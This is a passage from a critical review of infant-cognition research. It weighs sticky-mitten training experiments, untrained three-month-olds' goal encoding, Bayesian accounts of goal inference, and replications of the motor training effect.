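Csibra and Gergely raise two more serious difficulties. Associations with past actions don't help an infant interpret a new action, or a familiar one that an obstacle forces someone to do in an unfamiliar way. They also don't distinguish the goal of an action from its other regular effects. For example, running usually makes people sweat, but hardly anyone who sees a man running towards a bus stop thinks he is trying to sweat.

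### Goals as probabilities

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it easier to compare these accounts:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the probability of a goal once the infant has seen the action. P(goal), the prior, is the probability of that goal beforehand, and P(action | goal), the likelihood, is the probability of the action if the agent had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each possible goal, then scales the results so they add up to one.

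The efficiency principle belongs in the likelihood, P(action | goal). One common way to include it is to make this probability proportional to e^(−effort) among the actions that would achieve the goal, so that actions requiring more effort are less likely. Suppose that a circle can reach a ball by going straight, with an effort of 1, or by jumping, with an effort of 3 (the numbers are invented). If the way is clear, a circle whose goal is the ball will jump with a probability of about 0.12. If a wall blocks the straight route, the circle has to jump to reach the ball, so the probability of jumping is 1.

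Suppose the circle is either after the ball or jumping for the sake of jumping, and that the two goals were equally probable to begin with. Seeing it jump leaves them equally probable if there is a wall, but if there isn't, the probability that the circle is after the ball falls to about 0.11. Csibra and Gergely cite computational work by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe as showing that an observer can infer goals by assuming that actions are efficient.

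In the object-switch test, reaching to the bear on the left takes the same effort whether the person wants the bear or the place. The reach is therefore equally likely under either goal, so the infant can't learn which goal the person has by seeing it repeated, and her conclusion depends entirely on her prior. If she initially considered the object and the place equally probable goals, she still does after habituation and has no reason to look longer at either test event. If she gave the object a probability of 0.9, she expects the person to reach for the bear after the objects switch places. Woo et al. suggest that three-month-olds see a reach as having some goal but, unlike older infants, don't yet expect that goal to be an object.

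Experience of reaching could change the prior by teaching infants that people usually reach for objects rather than places. It could also change the likelihood by teaching them how much effort a movement takes or what it achieves. For an infant who has used a sticky mitten, touching a toy with one is a way to get it. Woo et al. point out that the toy moves with the mitten, so infants may learn from the training that contact changes the object. They cite evidence that trained three-month-olds pass the test only if the actor also wears a mitten. This fits a change in what infants think a mitten can do, but a new prior that applied only to mittened hands would predict the same result.

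A training effect is therefore not enough to establish the own-experience account, because the teleological account can also explain it if practice teaches infants what a reach achieves and how much effort it takes. The accounts differ more clearly on whether infants could have learned the same thing by watching.

### Predictions for five tests

The table gives each account's predictions in fairly simple form. In the claw and box tests, the infant watches the claw or box approach one of two toys. In the last test, an agent does something well beyond an infant's abilities, such as leaping over a wall to reach a ball. This test and the self-propelled box are the hardest cases for motor simulation to explain, but Gerson and Woodward's version allows infants to extend what they know by analogy. *Human infants' perception and understanding of others' actions* (2025), a critical review, says it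 is unresolved whether infants match only human actions to their own or can also match non-human ones.

| Test | Own-experience account | Teleological account | Agent-detection account | Associative accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained three-month-old watching a hand | No goal encoding, however clear the display | Goal encoding if the display makes the outcome clear and the action is efficient | Goal attribution if the infant recognises an agent and sees it choose | An expectation only if the infant has already learned how reaches usually end |
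| Trained three-month-old watching a hand | Goal encoding, with more benefit from acting than from watching | Improvement if training teaches the infant about effects or costs; watching could teach the same | No special benefit from acting | Improvement from seeing hand and toy move together, whoever moves them |
| Claw | No goal encoding, unless the infant connects the claw's action with her own | Goal encoding if the claw adapts its route to reach the same end | Goal attribution if the claw appears to control its own actions | An expectation only after the infant has learned what claws do |
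| Self-propelled box | No goal encoding by simulation; possible later by analogy | Goal encoding if the box takes an efficient route and adjusts it to obstacles | Goal attribution if the box responds to changes or makes choices; self-propulsion is not enough | An expectation if the box has repeatedly gone to the same toy, with or without signs of agency |
| Action no infant can perform | No goal encoding by simulation; possible later by analogy | Goal encoding if the action is efficient in its setting | Goal attribution if the infant recognises the performer as an agent | An expectation only if the infant has seen similar actions end in the same way |

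## Training three-month-olds with sticky mittens

Three-month-olds have seen many people reach for objects but cannot yet reach for and grasp one themselves. Researchers can therefore help some of them pick things up a month or two early and compare them with others of the same age.

### Where the mittens came from

Van den Berg and Gredebäck trace sticky mittens to at least the 1980s, when caregivers of children with severe motor problems, such as cerebral palsy, put Velcro mittens on the children and Velcro strips on their toys. In 2002 Needham, Barrett and Peterman tried this with healthy infants of three to four months. For ten minutes a day over two weeks, parents put the mittens on their infants, set lightweight toys in front of them and encouraged them to swat at the toys.

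After two weeks of training, the trained infants looked at the training toys for 68 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for untrained infants, but the two groups looked equally long at new toys. The trained infants also made about seven reaches in a four-minute test, while untrained infants made five. Later studies of the effect on reaching have had mixed results.

A sticky mitten lets an infant pick up a toy without opening her hand, aiming it carefully or closing her fingers, because the toy sticks to whatever part of the palm touches it. In the experiments that followed, the infants watched an adult close a hand round a toy, which they had not done themselves. Even the basic training effect therefore requires them to connect two rather different movements.

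### Training before or after the test

Sommerville and colleagues cut the training to a few minutes and combined it with Woodward's object-switch test. They studied 30 infants, aged from just under three months to just over four. Fifteen had the training before the test, and the other 15 had the test first. Another 17 infants began the experiment but cried too much to finish.

For the training, each infant sat on a caregiver's lap at a table, with a small teddy bear and a ball in front of her. She had three minutes with the toys bare-handed, then 200 seconds wearing the mittens. After a toy had stuck to a mitten for several seconds, the experimenter removed the toy and put it back on the table so the infant could try again. In the test, an actor wearing a similar white mitten grasped one of two toys, larger versions of the bear and ball, and held it still.

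Infants who trained before the test looked longer at new-object trials than at new-side trials, and 11 of the 15 showed this preference. Infants who took the test before training looked about equally at both, and only 4 of those 15 looked longer at new-object trials. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable (p < .04). The groups were similar in age, in how many trials they took to habituate, and in how long they looked during the test overall, but the trained infants looked longer at the first reach they saw. Sommerville and colleagues suggest that these infants may have recognised the reach as like their own action, or that acting had made them more interested in watching.

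This comparison shows that something in the training session mattered, but it does not identify what. Infants who took the test first had no earlier experience of the toys or the mittens. The actor's unfamiliar mitten probably does not explain their failure, since untrained three-month-olds the researchers had tested earlier also failed when the actor's hand was bare. It is harder to rule out that trained infants did better because they already knew the toys.

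To narrow down the explanation, Sommerville and colleagues compared the trained infants with one another. They measured how long each infant looked at a toy while touching it. Infants who did this more with the mittens on later showed a stronger preference for the new-object event on the first pair of test trials (r = .57). Their preference was not reliably correlated with the total time they had looked at the toys (r = .18), or with the time they had looked at and touched them with bare hands (r = .13). The researchers concluded that infants had learned from acting on the toys with the mittens, and that neither attention to the toys nor existing motor skill explained the result.

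With no more than 15 infants, a correlation of .57 is compatible with a true value from about .1 to .8, so its difference from .18 may be due to chance. An infant who was alert that day might also have played more with the mittens and paid closer attention to the test, without either causing the other.

The measurements help with the earlier doubt about whether infants in mittens pick up toys only by accident. While wearing the mittens, these infants made an average of 9.5 touches just after looking at the toy, and 5.9 touches that led them to look at it only afterwards. An infant who was trying to get the toy would show this pattern, but so would one who spent most of the session waving her arms and staring at the only two toys on the table.

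### Acting compared with watching

An infant who moves a toy with a mitten also sees a hand move by itself and carry something along. Biro and Leslie suggested that seeing this might be enough for her to recognise a goal. Gerson and Woodward (2014), in *Learning from their own actions*, tested this with 60 infants of about three and a half months. All of them first spent three minutes with the toys bare-handed. Thirty then had active training, three minutes with the mittens. The other 30 had observational training, in which an experimenter wearing a mitten moved the toys around on the table, a few centimetres beyond the infant's reach.

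The researchers paired each infant in the observational group with one in the active group, a procedure known as yoking. For example, if an infant in the active group had spent 40 seconds looking at the bear while touching it, the experimenter moved the bear until the infant's partner had watched for at least 40 seconds. The mittens increased the average time infants spent looking at a toy while touching it from 13 seconds with bare hands to 50 seconds. Infants in the observational group watched the experimenter's actions for an average of 66 seconds, somewhat longer than their partners had spent looking at the toys while touching them.

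In the object-switch test, infants who had used the mittens looked about 5.5 seconds longer at new-object trials than at new-side trials, after adjustment for the length of the training session. Infants who had watched showed no reliable preference. Their average difference was 3.4 seconds, and it must have favored the new-side trials, because otherwise the two groups would not have differed reliably. So watching does not seem to have produced even a weaker version of the effect.

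The yoking was not perfect. Infants in the active group typically made six or seven contacts with the toys over three minutes, whereas the observational group typically saw three, one right after another. Gerson and Woodward found no relation between the number of contacts and infants' preferences in the test. They also point out that studies in which spacing affects infants' learning usually leave gaps of hours or days, not seconds. These are reasonable answers, but they don't address the fact that the infants who watched saw an adult's hand instead of their own.

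A second paper from the same year, *The joint role of trained, untrained, and observed actions*, compared active and observational training with a third group who had only the session with bare hands. Gerson and Woodward again concluded that acting was uniquely informative. However, their results also suggested that how much infants learned from watching may have depended on how active they had been with the toys on their own. If so, observational training may help some infants even when it has no effect on the group average. Those infants could then learn from other people's actions as well as their own, and handling toys themselves, even clumsily, might prepare them to do so.

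### New toys and bare hands

If training taught infants something general about why people reach, they should be able to apply it to other toys. In the second study of *Learning from their own actions*, Gerson and Woodward trained 30 infants with a block and a smiley face, then tested them with the ball and the bear. The infants used the mittens about as actively as the earlier group, but showed no reliable preference in the test (p = .52).

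This result is weak evidence of a failure to generalise, though researchers often cite it as one. The infants also did not differ reliably from those who had trained with the ball and the bear (p = .14), so they may have had a smaller preference that the study could not detect. Another 27 infants began the study but did not provide usable data, almost as many as the 30 who did. Gerson and Woodward warn against concluding that infants of this age cannot generalise, and suggest that longer practice or more varied toys might help.

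The change of toys may also mean that training only made the ball and the bear more familiar, and so helped infants remember which one the hand had taken. But infants in the observational group had handled the same toys with bare hands and watched them for about a minute, and they still showed no preference. Familiarity therefore does not seem to be enough, though it may be necessary after such brief training.

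Woo et al. cite evidence that the benefit may also be limited to mittened hands. Liu (2019) takes such limits as evidence against the idea that infants acquire a new concept of action from the mittens, because a concept should apply more widely. An infant who had learned that people reach for things they want should expect this of bare-handed people too.

In Sommerville and colleagues' procedure, however, infants have just spent three minutes learning that they can't easily pick up toys with their bare hands, so they may not expect the actor's bare hand to do any better. Or they may not notice that the actor's bare hand is doing the same thing as their own mitten.

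### A reach over a barrier

Infants who did not generalise to new toys might still generalise to a new movement. Skerry, Carey and Spelke tested this in five experiments with a total of 112 three-month-olds (*First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, 2013). Their test used one object instead of two. Infants watched a video of a person in a mitten reaching in an arch over a barrier, grasping a ball and bringing it back towards her body. The barrier's height varied from trial to trial, and the height of the reach varied with it.

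After habituation, the researchers removed the barrier. On some test trials the person still reached in an arch, a familiar movement but now an unnecessary detour. On others she reached straight for the ball, which was new but now the most efficient path. As in the experiment with the jumping circle, an infant who had understood the arch as a way past the barrier should look longer at the arched reach.

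The first three experiments differed only in what happened before the video. In the first, 20 infants spent three minutes with the toys while wearing sticky mittens. Another 20 had the same toys but mittens without Velcro, and 20 more had no training. Only the infants with sticky mittens looked reliably longer at the arched reach. The other two groups tended to look longer at the straight reach, but the difference was not reliable.

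The last two experiments tested two other explanations for why infants with working mittens looked longer at the arch. They might have made many straight reaches themselves, and so found the arch more unusual. They might also have become more interested in objects, and looked longer because the barrier had disappeared from an otherwise familiar scene. All 52 infants trained with working mittens and saw the same test trials. For half of them, the barrier stood between the hand and the ball during habituation, as before. For the other half, it stood on the far side of the ball, so the person had no reason to reach in an arch.

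As before, the infants who had seen the barrier in the way looked longer at the arching reach once the barrier was gone. Those who had seen it on the far side had no preference, although they had done the same training and the barrier had disappeared for them too. The difference between the two groups was only just reliable (p = .045), but neither the infants' own straight reaches nor a general interest in objects easily explains it.

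The infants trained at a table with no barriers, where they could reach directly for the toys, so they could not have learned from training that people go around things only when they must. Skerry and colleagues infer that infants already had some expectation that agents act efficiently, and that training let them apply it by showing them what the reach was for. They acknowledge that infants might have learned to expect efficiency before training, from watching people or from their own movements, though they doubt that a three-month-old's movements alone would be enough.

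This is evidence against the motor-simulation version of the own-experience account, because the infants had not reached over anything, yet they made sense of a reach over a barrier. It is not evidence against Gerson and Woodward's version, because the relation between hand and object is the same whichever path the hand takes. Their version doesn't by itself explain why infants expected the path to straighten once the barrier was gone, but the efficiency principle does.

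The teleological account holds that infants already expect people to act efficiently, so it has to explain why they needed training. Skerry and colleagues answer that an observer must know an action's goal to judge whether the action is efficient. Later experiments with clearer displays support this answer, because three-month-olds succeeded without having used mittens.

### What infants might learn from the mittens

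In a few minutes with working mittens, an infant practises moving her arm towards toys, sees her own hand carry a toy about, finds out that touching a toy can move it, and spends time looking at the toys. The table shows how much of this experience each comparison group had before the test.

| Part of the experience | Test before training (Sommerville and colleagues) | Watching an experimenter (Gerson and Woodward) | Mittens without Velcro (Skerry and colleagues) |
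|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in moving the arm towards toys | None | With bare hands only | Yes |
| Sight of the infant's own hand carrying a toy | None | Little, if any | Little, if any |
| Evidence that touching a toy with a mitten moves it | None | Yes, from an adult's hand | Little |
| Time looking at the toys | None | Yes | Yes, though perhaps less |

Sommerville and colleagues' comparison does not separate these possibilities, apart from what the correlations suggest. Gerson and Woodward's observational group makes it unlikely that attending to the toys or seeing a mitten move them is enough. Skerry and colleagues' infants with non-sticky mittens had as much time to practise moving their arms, so practice alone does not seem to be enough either. However, those infants neither succeeded in getting a toy nor saw one move with their hand, so the comparison cannot show which of the two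 mattered.

The two controls together don't show that infants have to move the toys themselves, because the controls used different tests and infants might need different information for each. One used the object-switch test, where encoding the goal requires an infant to work out which of two toys the hand is after. The other used a reach over a barrier, where there is only one toy but the infant has to take account of what is in the way.

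It is also uncertain what infants learn by moving the toys. Skerry and colleagues suggest that infants may come to expect people to have objects as their goals, may learn how much effort a longer reach takes, or may just pay more attention when someone else reaches. They lean towards the idea that infants learn about cause and effect, namely that a hand can take hold of an object and bring it towards the body. The infants in non-sticky mittens had also encountered the toys and presumably tried to touch them, but their hands had little effect.

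An experiment by Rakison and Krogh, which van den Berg and Gredebäck describe, gives this idea some support. Infants of four and a half months played with toys while wearing either sticky or ordinary mittens, then watched one ball run into another. Only those who had used sticky mittens responded to the collision as cause and effect. The event involved no hand and nobody with a goal, so the mittens can apparently teach infants something about contact and movement that has nothing to do with people. As with Gerson and Woodward's toys, the infants did not extend what they had learned to new situations.

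Even researchers who expect infants' own actions to matter now accept this ambiguity. In *Exploring infant action processing*, Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff write that the mittens may work through the conceptual, statistical or physical information infants gain by acting, rather than through the motor experience itself. Meltzoff proposed the "like me" account, so he has no obvious reason to play down what infants learn from their own movements.

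Researchers could separate the effect of controlling a reach from the effect of seeing its result by moving infants' arms for them. An experimenter might gently guide an infant's mittened hand to a toy and then move the two together. If the infant then encoded the goal of another person's reach, they would have learned to do so from seeing what their hand did to the toy, not from controlling the movement. Libertus and Needham did something related when they asked parents to bring toys to infants' hands, but they were studying whether the infants' own reaching improved.

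## Three-month-olds who have had no training

*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) describes two seemingly contradictory findings about infants who cannot yet reach. After practice with sticky mittens, these infants come to expect people to reach efficiently and for particular objects. Under some conditions, though, infants of the same age have these expectations without any practice. If so, infants don't need to have picked anything up to form these expectations, and untrained infants may have failed in the mittens experiments because a hand that closes on a toy and stays still gave them too little information.

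### A box and a person

Yuyan Luo tested three-month-olds with an agent that had no hands. In *Three-month-old infants attribute goals to a non-human agent* (2011), infants repeatedly watched a box move by itself to one of two objects. After the objects switched places, the infants looked longer when the box went to the object it had not approached before. Infants who had first seen the box approach a lone object did not.

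In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, Luo and Baillargeon (2005) tested five-month-olds to ask whether infants first learn about goals from people or can reason from the start about anything with suitable features, such as self-propelled movement. Luo's later result counts against the idea that infants start with people, because her three-month-olds succeeded with a box at an age when infants usually fail with a hand. The difference between her results with one object and with two also fits the agent-detection account, which holds that infants need to see an agent choose.

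Choi, Mou and Luo (2018) studied how infants respond to a person instead, in *How do 3-month-old infants attribute preferences to a human agent?* Woo et al. cite this work as evidence that three-month-olds consider what an actor can see, and do not treat her action as goal-directed if she cannot see what matters. Infants who saw no goals in people's actions would have no reason to respond differently depending on what the actor could see.

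These studies don't explain why untrained infants failed with the mittened actor in Sommerville and colleagues' study. To find out, researchers have to change one feature of a reach at a time.

### A touch that makes a ball light up

In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) suspected that infants have trouble understanding what happens when someone picks something up. Whether a ball rises with a hand depends on how heavy it is and how hard the hand grips it, and infants can see neither. They may find it easier to understand a touch that immediately makes the ball light up.

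The researchers ran five experiments with 152 untrained infants. They used Skerry and colleagues' test, which measures whether infants look longer at an arched reach for a ball than at a straight one once the barrier is gone.

| What infants saw before the test | Number of infants | Arched reach (seconds) | Straight reach (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand lifts the ball over the barrier | 20 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
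| Bare hand lifts the ball over the barrier | 20 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Ball lights up when touched, barrier in the way | 20 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Ball lights up when touched, barrier behind the ball | 20 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Ball lights up after a gap and a delay, barrier in the way | 20 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
| Repeat: ball lights up when touched | 26 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Repeat: ball lights up after a gap and a delay | 26 | 11.4 | 12.9 |

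When the person lifted the ball, the results were weak. Infants who watched a bare hand looked reliably longer at the arch (p = .043), but they did not differ reliably from those who watched a gloved hand. In an exploratory analysis, the preference was stronger when infants could see more of the hand. It was weakest with the mitten in Skerry and colleagues' videos, stronger with the glove, and strongest with the bare hand. Earlier experimenters may have made untrained infants look less capable than they are by covering the actor's hand.

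Results were clearer when the person touched the ball with her fingertips and it lit up with a soft sound. Infants looked longer at the arched reach if the barrier had been in her way, but not if it had stood behind the ball. The researchers had added the barriers to the videos digitally, so the hand moved the same way for both groups. Kunin and colleagues found that visual novelty can also lengthen looking, but here it should have favored the straight reach, which the infants had not seen before.

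In the fourth experiment, the hand stopped two centimetres above the ball, which lit up half a second later. Infants now looked about equally at the two reaches. They had seen the same light and heard the same sound, so an eye-catching effect is not enough, and the hand apparently has to look like its cause.

The fifth experiment repeated the comparison between contact and gap with 52 new infants. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, and nobody running the sessions knew which version an infant was watching. The difference between the two versions was larger than before and statistically reliable (p = .003). This is some of the best evidence that untrained three-month-olds can make sense of a reach.

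It is less certain that the infants were judging efficiency. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a reviewer's suggestion that infants may have looked longer at the arching reach because the barrier had vanished from the hand's usual path, not because they expected the hand to take the shortest way. The control group does not rule this out, because its barrier was behind the ball and never on that path. The researchers suggest testing this by comparing solid walls with objects such as arches and shelves. Even if the reviewer's explanation is right, infants related the barrier to the reach only when the hand seemed to change the ball.

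The findings also suggest how sticky mittens might work. If an infant already expects people to change things by touching them, moving toys by touch may help her apply this expectation to other people's reaches.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that infants are born expecting people to cause changes by contact. Infants could have learned to expect this by watching people for three months. Newborns look longer at some causal events than at similar non-causal ones, but no one has shown that they think of people as causes.

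### Reaching for an object or for a place

These experiments used only one ball, so infants did not have to work out which object the person was after. In the object-switch test, they have to work this out and also decide whether the object matters more than its location. Woo et al. suggest that older infants have learned which goals usually go with which actions. People generally reach for particular objects, but they walk or climb to particular places, and a person dancing may have no goal beyond the movement. Three-month-olds may not have learned this yet.

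Woo, Liu and Spelke (2021) distinguished two reasons why untrained infants might fail the object-switch test in *Open-Minded, Not Naïve*, a first report on this work. Infants may not realise that someone who touches a toy is about to do something with it, in which case a visible effect on the toy should help. Or they may not know whether the person wants the toy or is reaching for a particular place, in which case they also need to see what the person does when the toy is somewhere else.

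The first experiment added an effect to Woodward's usual design. An actor looked at one of two toys, a bear or a ball, then reached for it and touched it. Both toys changed color and a bell rang for about two seconds. The researchers made both toys change so that the untouched toy would not change color for the first time during the test. The infants still looked equally at the two test events.

In the second experiment, the actor kept reaching for the same toy, which alternated between the middle of the room and one side. For the test, the researchers put this toy on the other side, where he had never reached, and the untouched toy in one of the familiar places. Infants looked longer when he reached for the untouched toy, even though he had often reached there before.

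In the third experiment, the actor always reached to the same side, where two objects alternated. At test, a third object he had never touched stood there. Infants now looked longer when he reached to a new place. But his arm had also followed the same path every time, so they might have learned the movement instead of the place. In the fourth, the actor therefore sat at one side of the room and reached straight ahead, then moved to the middle for the test. His arm had to take a new diagonal path to either side, and infants still looked longer when he reached to the new place.

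| What infants saw before the test | Number of infants | New object (seconds) | New place (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 20 | 22.00 | 22.02 |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 24 | 13.21 | 9.52 |
| Reaches to one place for two objects | 24 | 7.33 | 13.23 |
| The same, with new arm paths at test | 24 | 9.25 | 14.99 |
| Hand falls on one object in two places | 24 | 11.43 | 11.60 |

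Infants might produce the middle three results without encoding any goal. Before the test, one feature of the scene stayed the same while another kept changing. An infant who was used to seeing the hand in different places might take little notice of another new place but still notice when the hand touched a different toy.

The last experiment tests this explanation for the toy. The researchers repeated the second experiment, but the actor looked away and let his arm drop so that the back of his hand landed on the toy. The toy appeared in the same places and changed color as before, yet infants looked equally at the two test events. Their response differed reliably from that of the infants who had watched him reach (p = .034). Infants' responses therefore depended on the kind of movement as well as on what stayed the same.

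This control changed the part of the hand that made contact, the way the arm moved and the direction of the actor's gaze all at once, so it doesn't show which of these the infants relied on, as Woo et al. acknowledge. The place experiments had no version in which the arm simply fell, so the infants in them might just have learned where the hand and the flash usually appeared. The evidence that three-month-olds encode a place as a goal is therefore weaker than the evidence for an object.

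Because each infant saw only one actor, the results are also evidence only of goal encoding, not of goal attribution.

### A worked example

Woo et al. illustrate their proposal with a diagram of infants' expectations but give no numbers. The calculation below, which is not their model, uses Bayes' rule with invented numbers to show how the reasoning could work.

Suppose an infant considers only two possible goals, the bear and the left side of the room, and thinks they are equally probable. She expects a person to act in line with his goal nine times out of ten. If the bear is always on the left, she will still consider the two goals equally probable however many reaches she sees.

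Now suppose that the bear alternates between the left and the middle, and that the infant sees six reaches for it, the smallest number that Woo et al. showed before the test. Three of these go to the left, so they are equally probable under both goals. The other three go to the middle. Each has a probability of 0.9 if the person wants the bear, but only 0.1 if he is trying to reach the left side. The ratio between the two explanations is therefore:

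(0.9 / 0.1)³ = 9³ = 729

The infant should now favor the bear by 729 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. If the hand had always gone to the left while the objects changed, she would favor the place just as strongly.

The ratio depends heavily on the error rate. If the infant expected people to act against their goals three times in ten, the same six reaches would favor the bear by only about 13 to 1. The calculation assumes that she remembers every reach, and it does not predict how many seconds she will look.

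Suppose an infant began by favoring objects over places as the goal of a reach by 9 to 1, as an older infant might. After seeing six reaches to one place for changing objects, she would still end up favoring the place by 81 to 1. Success in the place experiments therefore doesn't show that three-month-olds began without a preference. The main evidence for that is their equal looking in the first experiment, which is a null result. If the proposal is right, six-month-olds should also be able to learn that a person is reaching for a place, so testing them would be useful.

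Luo's result with a box is harder to explain this way. The box also kept going to one object in one place, so an infant who considered both goals equally probable should have looked equally long at both events after the objects switched places. Perhaps three-month-olds have different expectations about boxes than about hands, but Woo et al.'s proposal doesn't explain why.

### Small samples, video calls and flashing toys

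Woo et al.'s five samples total 116, but only about 95 different infants took part, because 21 were in both of the last two experiments. The researchers registered their methods and analyses in advance, which gave them less freedom to search for a favorable result. The main object and place findings were fairly strong (p = .007 and p = .003), but the difference between the first and second experiments, which is central to the argument, was only just statistically significant (p = .049).

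Another problem with that comparison is that the testing conditions changed. The researchers ran the first experiment in their laboratory, but the pandemic forced them to test the remaining infants at home over Zoom. They also changed the actor, the toys and the room, and allowed more and longer trials. Infants looked for much longer in the laboratory. So the second group may have done better because of one of these changes, rather than because they had seen the toy in two places.

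Woo et al. offer several replies. Their additional analyses showed that the new rules for the trials did not change the findings. The actor in the first experiment used both hands during the test, which could have confused infants, but infants in the fourth experiment coped with this. Infants who watched the falling hand had no preference, so testing at home did not always produce one. Looking was also no harder to measure over video, since Woo et al. reported agreement between observers of .97 for the second experiment and .88 for the first.

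These replies make it less likely that the change of setting explains the results, but the researchers did not test this directly by repeating the ambiguous reaches over Zoom. The first experiment could also have missed a modest preference. Its results are compatible with a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, only slightly smaller than the 0.39 they found in the second experiment.

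The experiments relied on flashing toys, which limits how far the results apply to everyday life, where toys don't normally change color when touched. Woo et al. did not test whether infants could follow a reach for a moving bear that stayed the same color, and Liu and colleagues found only a weak preference when a bare hand lifted an ordinary ball. The experiments show that untrained infants can encode a goal when the action has an obvious effect, but not that they usually do so when a parent picks up a cup.

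The infants also had some experience of acting on things. Liu and colleagues point out that three-month-olds bump into toys and bat them away, and a baby who hits a rattle can learn that touching it makes a noise. Supporters of the own-experience account could argue that this clumsy contact was enough to help infants understand a touch that lights up a ball. The findings count against the claim that infants must first learn to grasp, but they don't show that infants' own movements contribute nothing.

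### Replies and further tests

Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, who emphasise infants' own actions, cite both Woo et al. and Liu and Almeida when they discuss the mittens. They argue that separating motor learning from other kinds of learning would help clarify what movement itself contributes.

New data on three-month-olds are harder to interpret. *Exploring 3- and 11-month-olds' understanding of social versus nonsocial goals* (Yuen and Hamlin, 2025) reports preliminary results from two preregistered studies. The 52 three-month-olds tested so far, of a planned 64, showed evidence of attributing a location goal only in the social condition. In the other study, which measured eye movements, 36 eleven-month-olds showed such evidence only in the nonsocial condition.

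The younger infants' result supports the view that three-month-olds can treat a place as a goal. But Woo et al.'s infants were watching a man touch objects by himself, which seems closer to a nonsocial situation. Yuen and Hamlin call their results surprising, and a pattern that reverses between three and eleven months needs confirmation before it is used to support a theory.

They did the work partly because other researchers had failed to replicate some influential findings about infants' understanding of minds. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports a large test of whether infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill over one who pushes it down. The researchers tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and could include 567, all between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About 49 percent of those included preferred the helper, no different from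 chance. Woo et al. cite the original hill-climbing studies among their evidence that infants understand actions they have never performed.

This result does not directly challenge the work on reaching, because infants could understand that a character is trying to climb a hill without preferring whoever helps it. But it shows that well-known findings from small groups of infants may not hold up in a much larger sample. Liu and colleagues have repeated their own main result, but Elizabeth Spelke is an author of both their paper and Woo et al.'s, so a replication by an independent laboratory would be especially valuable.

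## Replications and pooled analyses of the training effect

Researchers have claimed both that sticky mittens help infants reach for things themselves and that they change how infants see other people's reaches. If the own-experience account is right, these effects should occur together, because the mittens are supposed to work by giving infants early experience of reaching. But researchers have mostly tested the two claims in separate studies, and the results do not match.

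### Whether trained infants reach more

The 2002 study that introduced the mittens compared trained infants with untrained infants. The trained infants may have reached more because of the practice, but they had also seen more of the toys and been encouraged more by their parents. In *Teach to Reach*, Libertus and Needham (2010) therefore added a group whose parents moved the toys around and brought them to the infants' hands. Parents in both groups ran the sessions for ten minutes a day over two weeks, starting when the infants were a little under three months old. The researchers then measured the proportion of time infants spent reaching for or grasping a rattle on the table in front of them.

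According to van den Berg and Gredebäck, infants who used the mittens went from reaching 12 percent of the time to 30 percent, and infants whose parents brought them the toys went from 5 percent to 12. The mittens group's gain was much larger in percentage points, but that group was already reaching more than twice as much before the training. This initial difference was not statistically reliable, but it makes the result hard to interpret. Both groups ended up reaching about two and a half times as much as they had at the start. If infants normally improve in proportion to what they can already do, the mittens may have added nothing.

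Several later papers reused these infants as a comparison group, so those papers are not independent checks. The table gives the figures from van den Berg and Gredebäck's review.

| Training | Time spent reaching and grasping, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens (2010) | 12% | 30% |
| Parent brings toys to the infant's hands (2010) | 5% | 12% |
| No training (2010) | Not tested | 15% |
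| Parent encourages reaching but does not help (2014) | 11% | 16% |
| Toy attached to the infant's wrist, no encouragement (2014) | 8% | 13% |
| Sticky mittens, infants with an autistic sibling (2014) | 13% | 31% |

Libertus and his colleagues also saw the infants from the 2010 study again at 15 months. Those who had used the mittens held a toy for 56 percent of a play session, compared with 32 percent for those whose parents had brought them toys. This could be a lasting effect of two weeks' training, or the mitten group may have been keener on grasping all along.

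Two studies with new infants were less encouraging. Wiesen and colleagues, in *Active Motor Training Has Long-term Effects on Infants' Object Exploration*, found no advantage in reaching or grasping straight after training. Two months later, the trained infants held a toy for 32 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the comparison group, but they still did not reach more. Needham and her colleagues gave four-month-olds only nine minutes of training, and the infants' reaching did not reliably increase.

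The comparison groups in most of this work did little reaching of their own. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* points out that this makes it unclear whether sticky mittens add anything to ordinary practice. Williams and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, tested this with 24 infants who were not yet reaching. Some practised with sticky mittens over 16 days and others with non-sticky ones, while 13 infants of the same age had no training. Both mitten groups improved, but by the last day only the non-sticky group differed reliably from the untrained infants, touching the toy more often while looking at it.

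The study's abstract does not report a reliable difference in touching between the two kinds of mittens, so the study is weak evidence that non-sticky mittens are better. It does suggest that infants can learn from trying to touch a toy even if the toy never sticks. Some researchers have objected that the Velcro may have felt unpleasant on the infants' bare fingers, but van den Berg and Gredebäck cite further analyses in which contact with Velcro did not discourage infants from touching the toys.

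### The Swedish study

Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of the motor effect, reported in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*. They registered their plans before collecting data and randomly assigned 96 three-month-olds in Uppsala to sticky mittens, observational training or no training. Parents in the first two groups trained their infants at home for two weeks with rattling Duplo blocks. In the observational group, the parent brought each block to the infant's hand, but it did not stick.

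Before and after the training, the researchers gave the infants the same rattle task that Libertus and Needham had used. They also taped small motion sensors to each infant's thumb and index finger and offered a toy on eight trials. They measured how often the infant reached, how smoothly the hand moved, and how far it opened.

| Group (32 infants in each) | Reaches before | Reaches after |
|---|---|---|
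| Sticky mittens | 83 | 124 |
| Observational training | 74 | 114 |
| No training | 84 | 133 |

All three groups reached more after two weeks, and training made no detectable difference to the increase (p = .97). The share of time infants spent reaching and grasping in the rattle task rose from about 4 percent to 10 percent across the sample, again without a reliable difference between groups. Sticky mittens did not make infants' movements smoother or help them prepare their hands to grasp.

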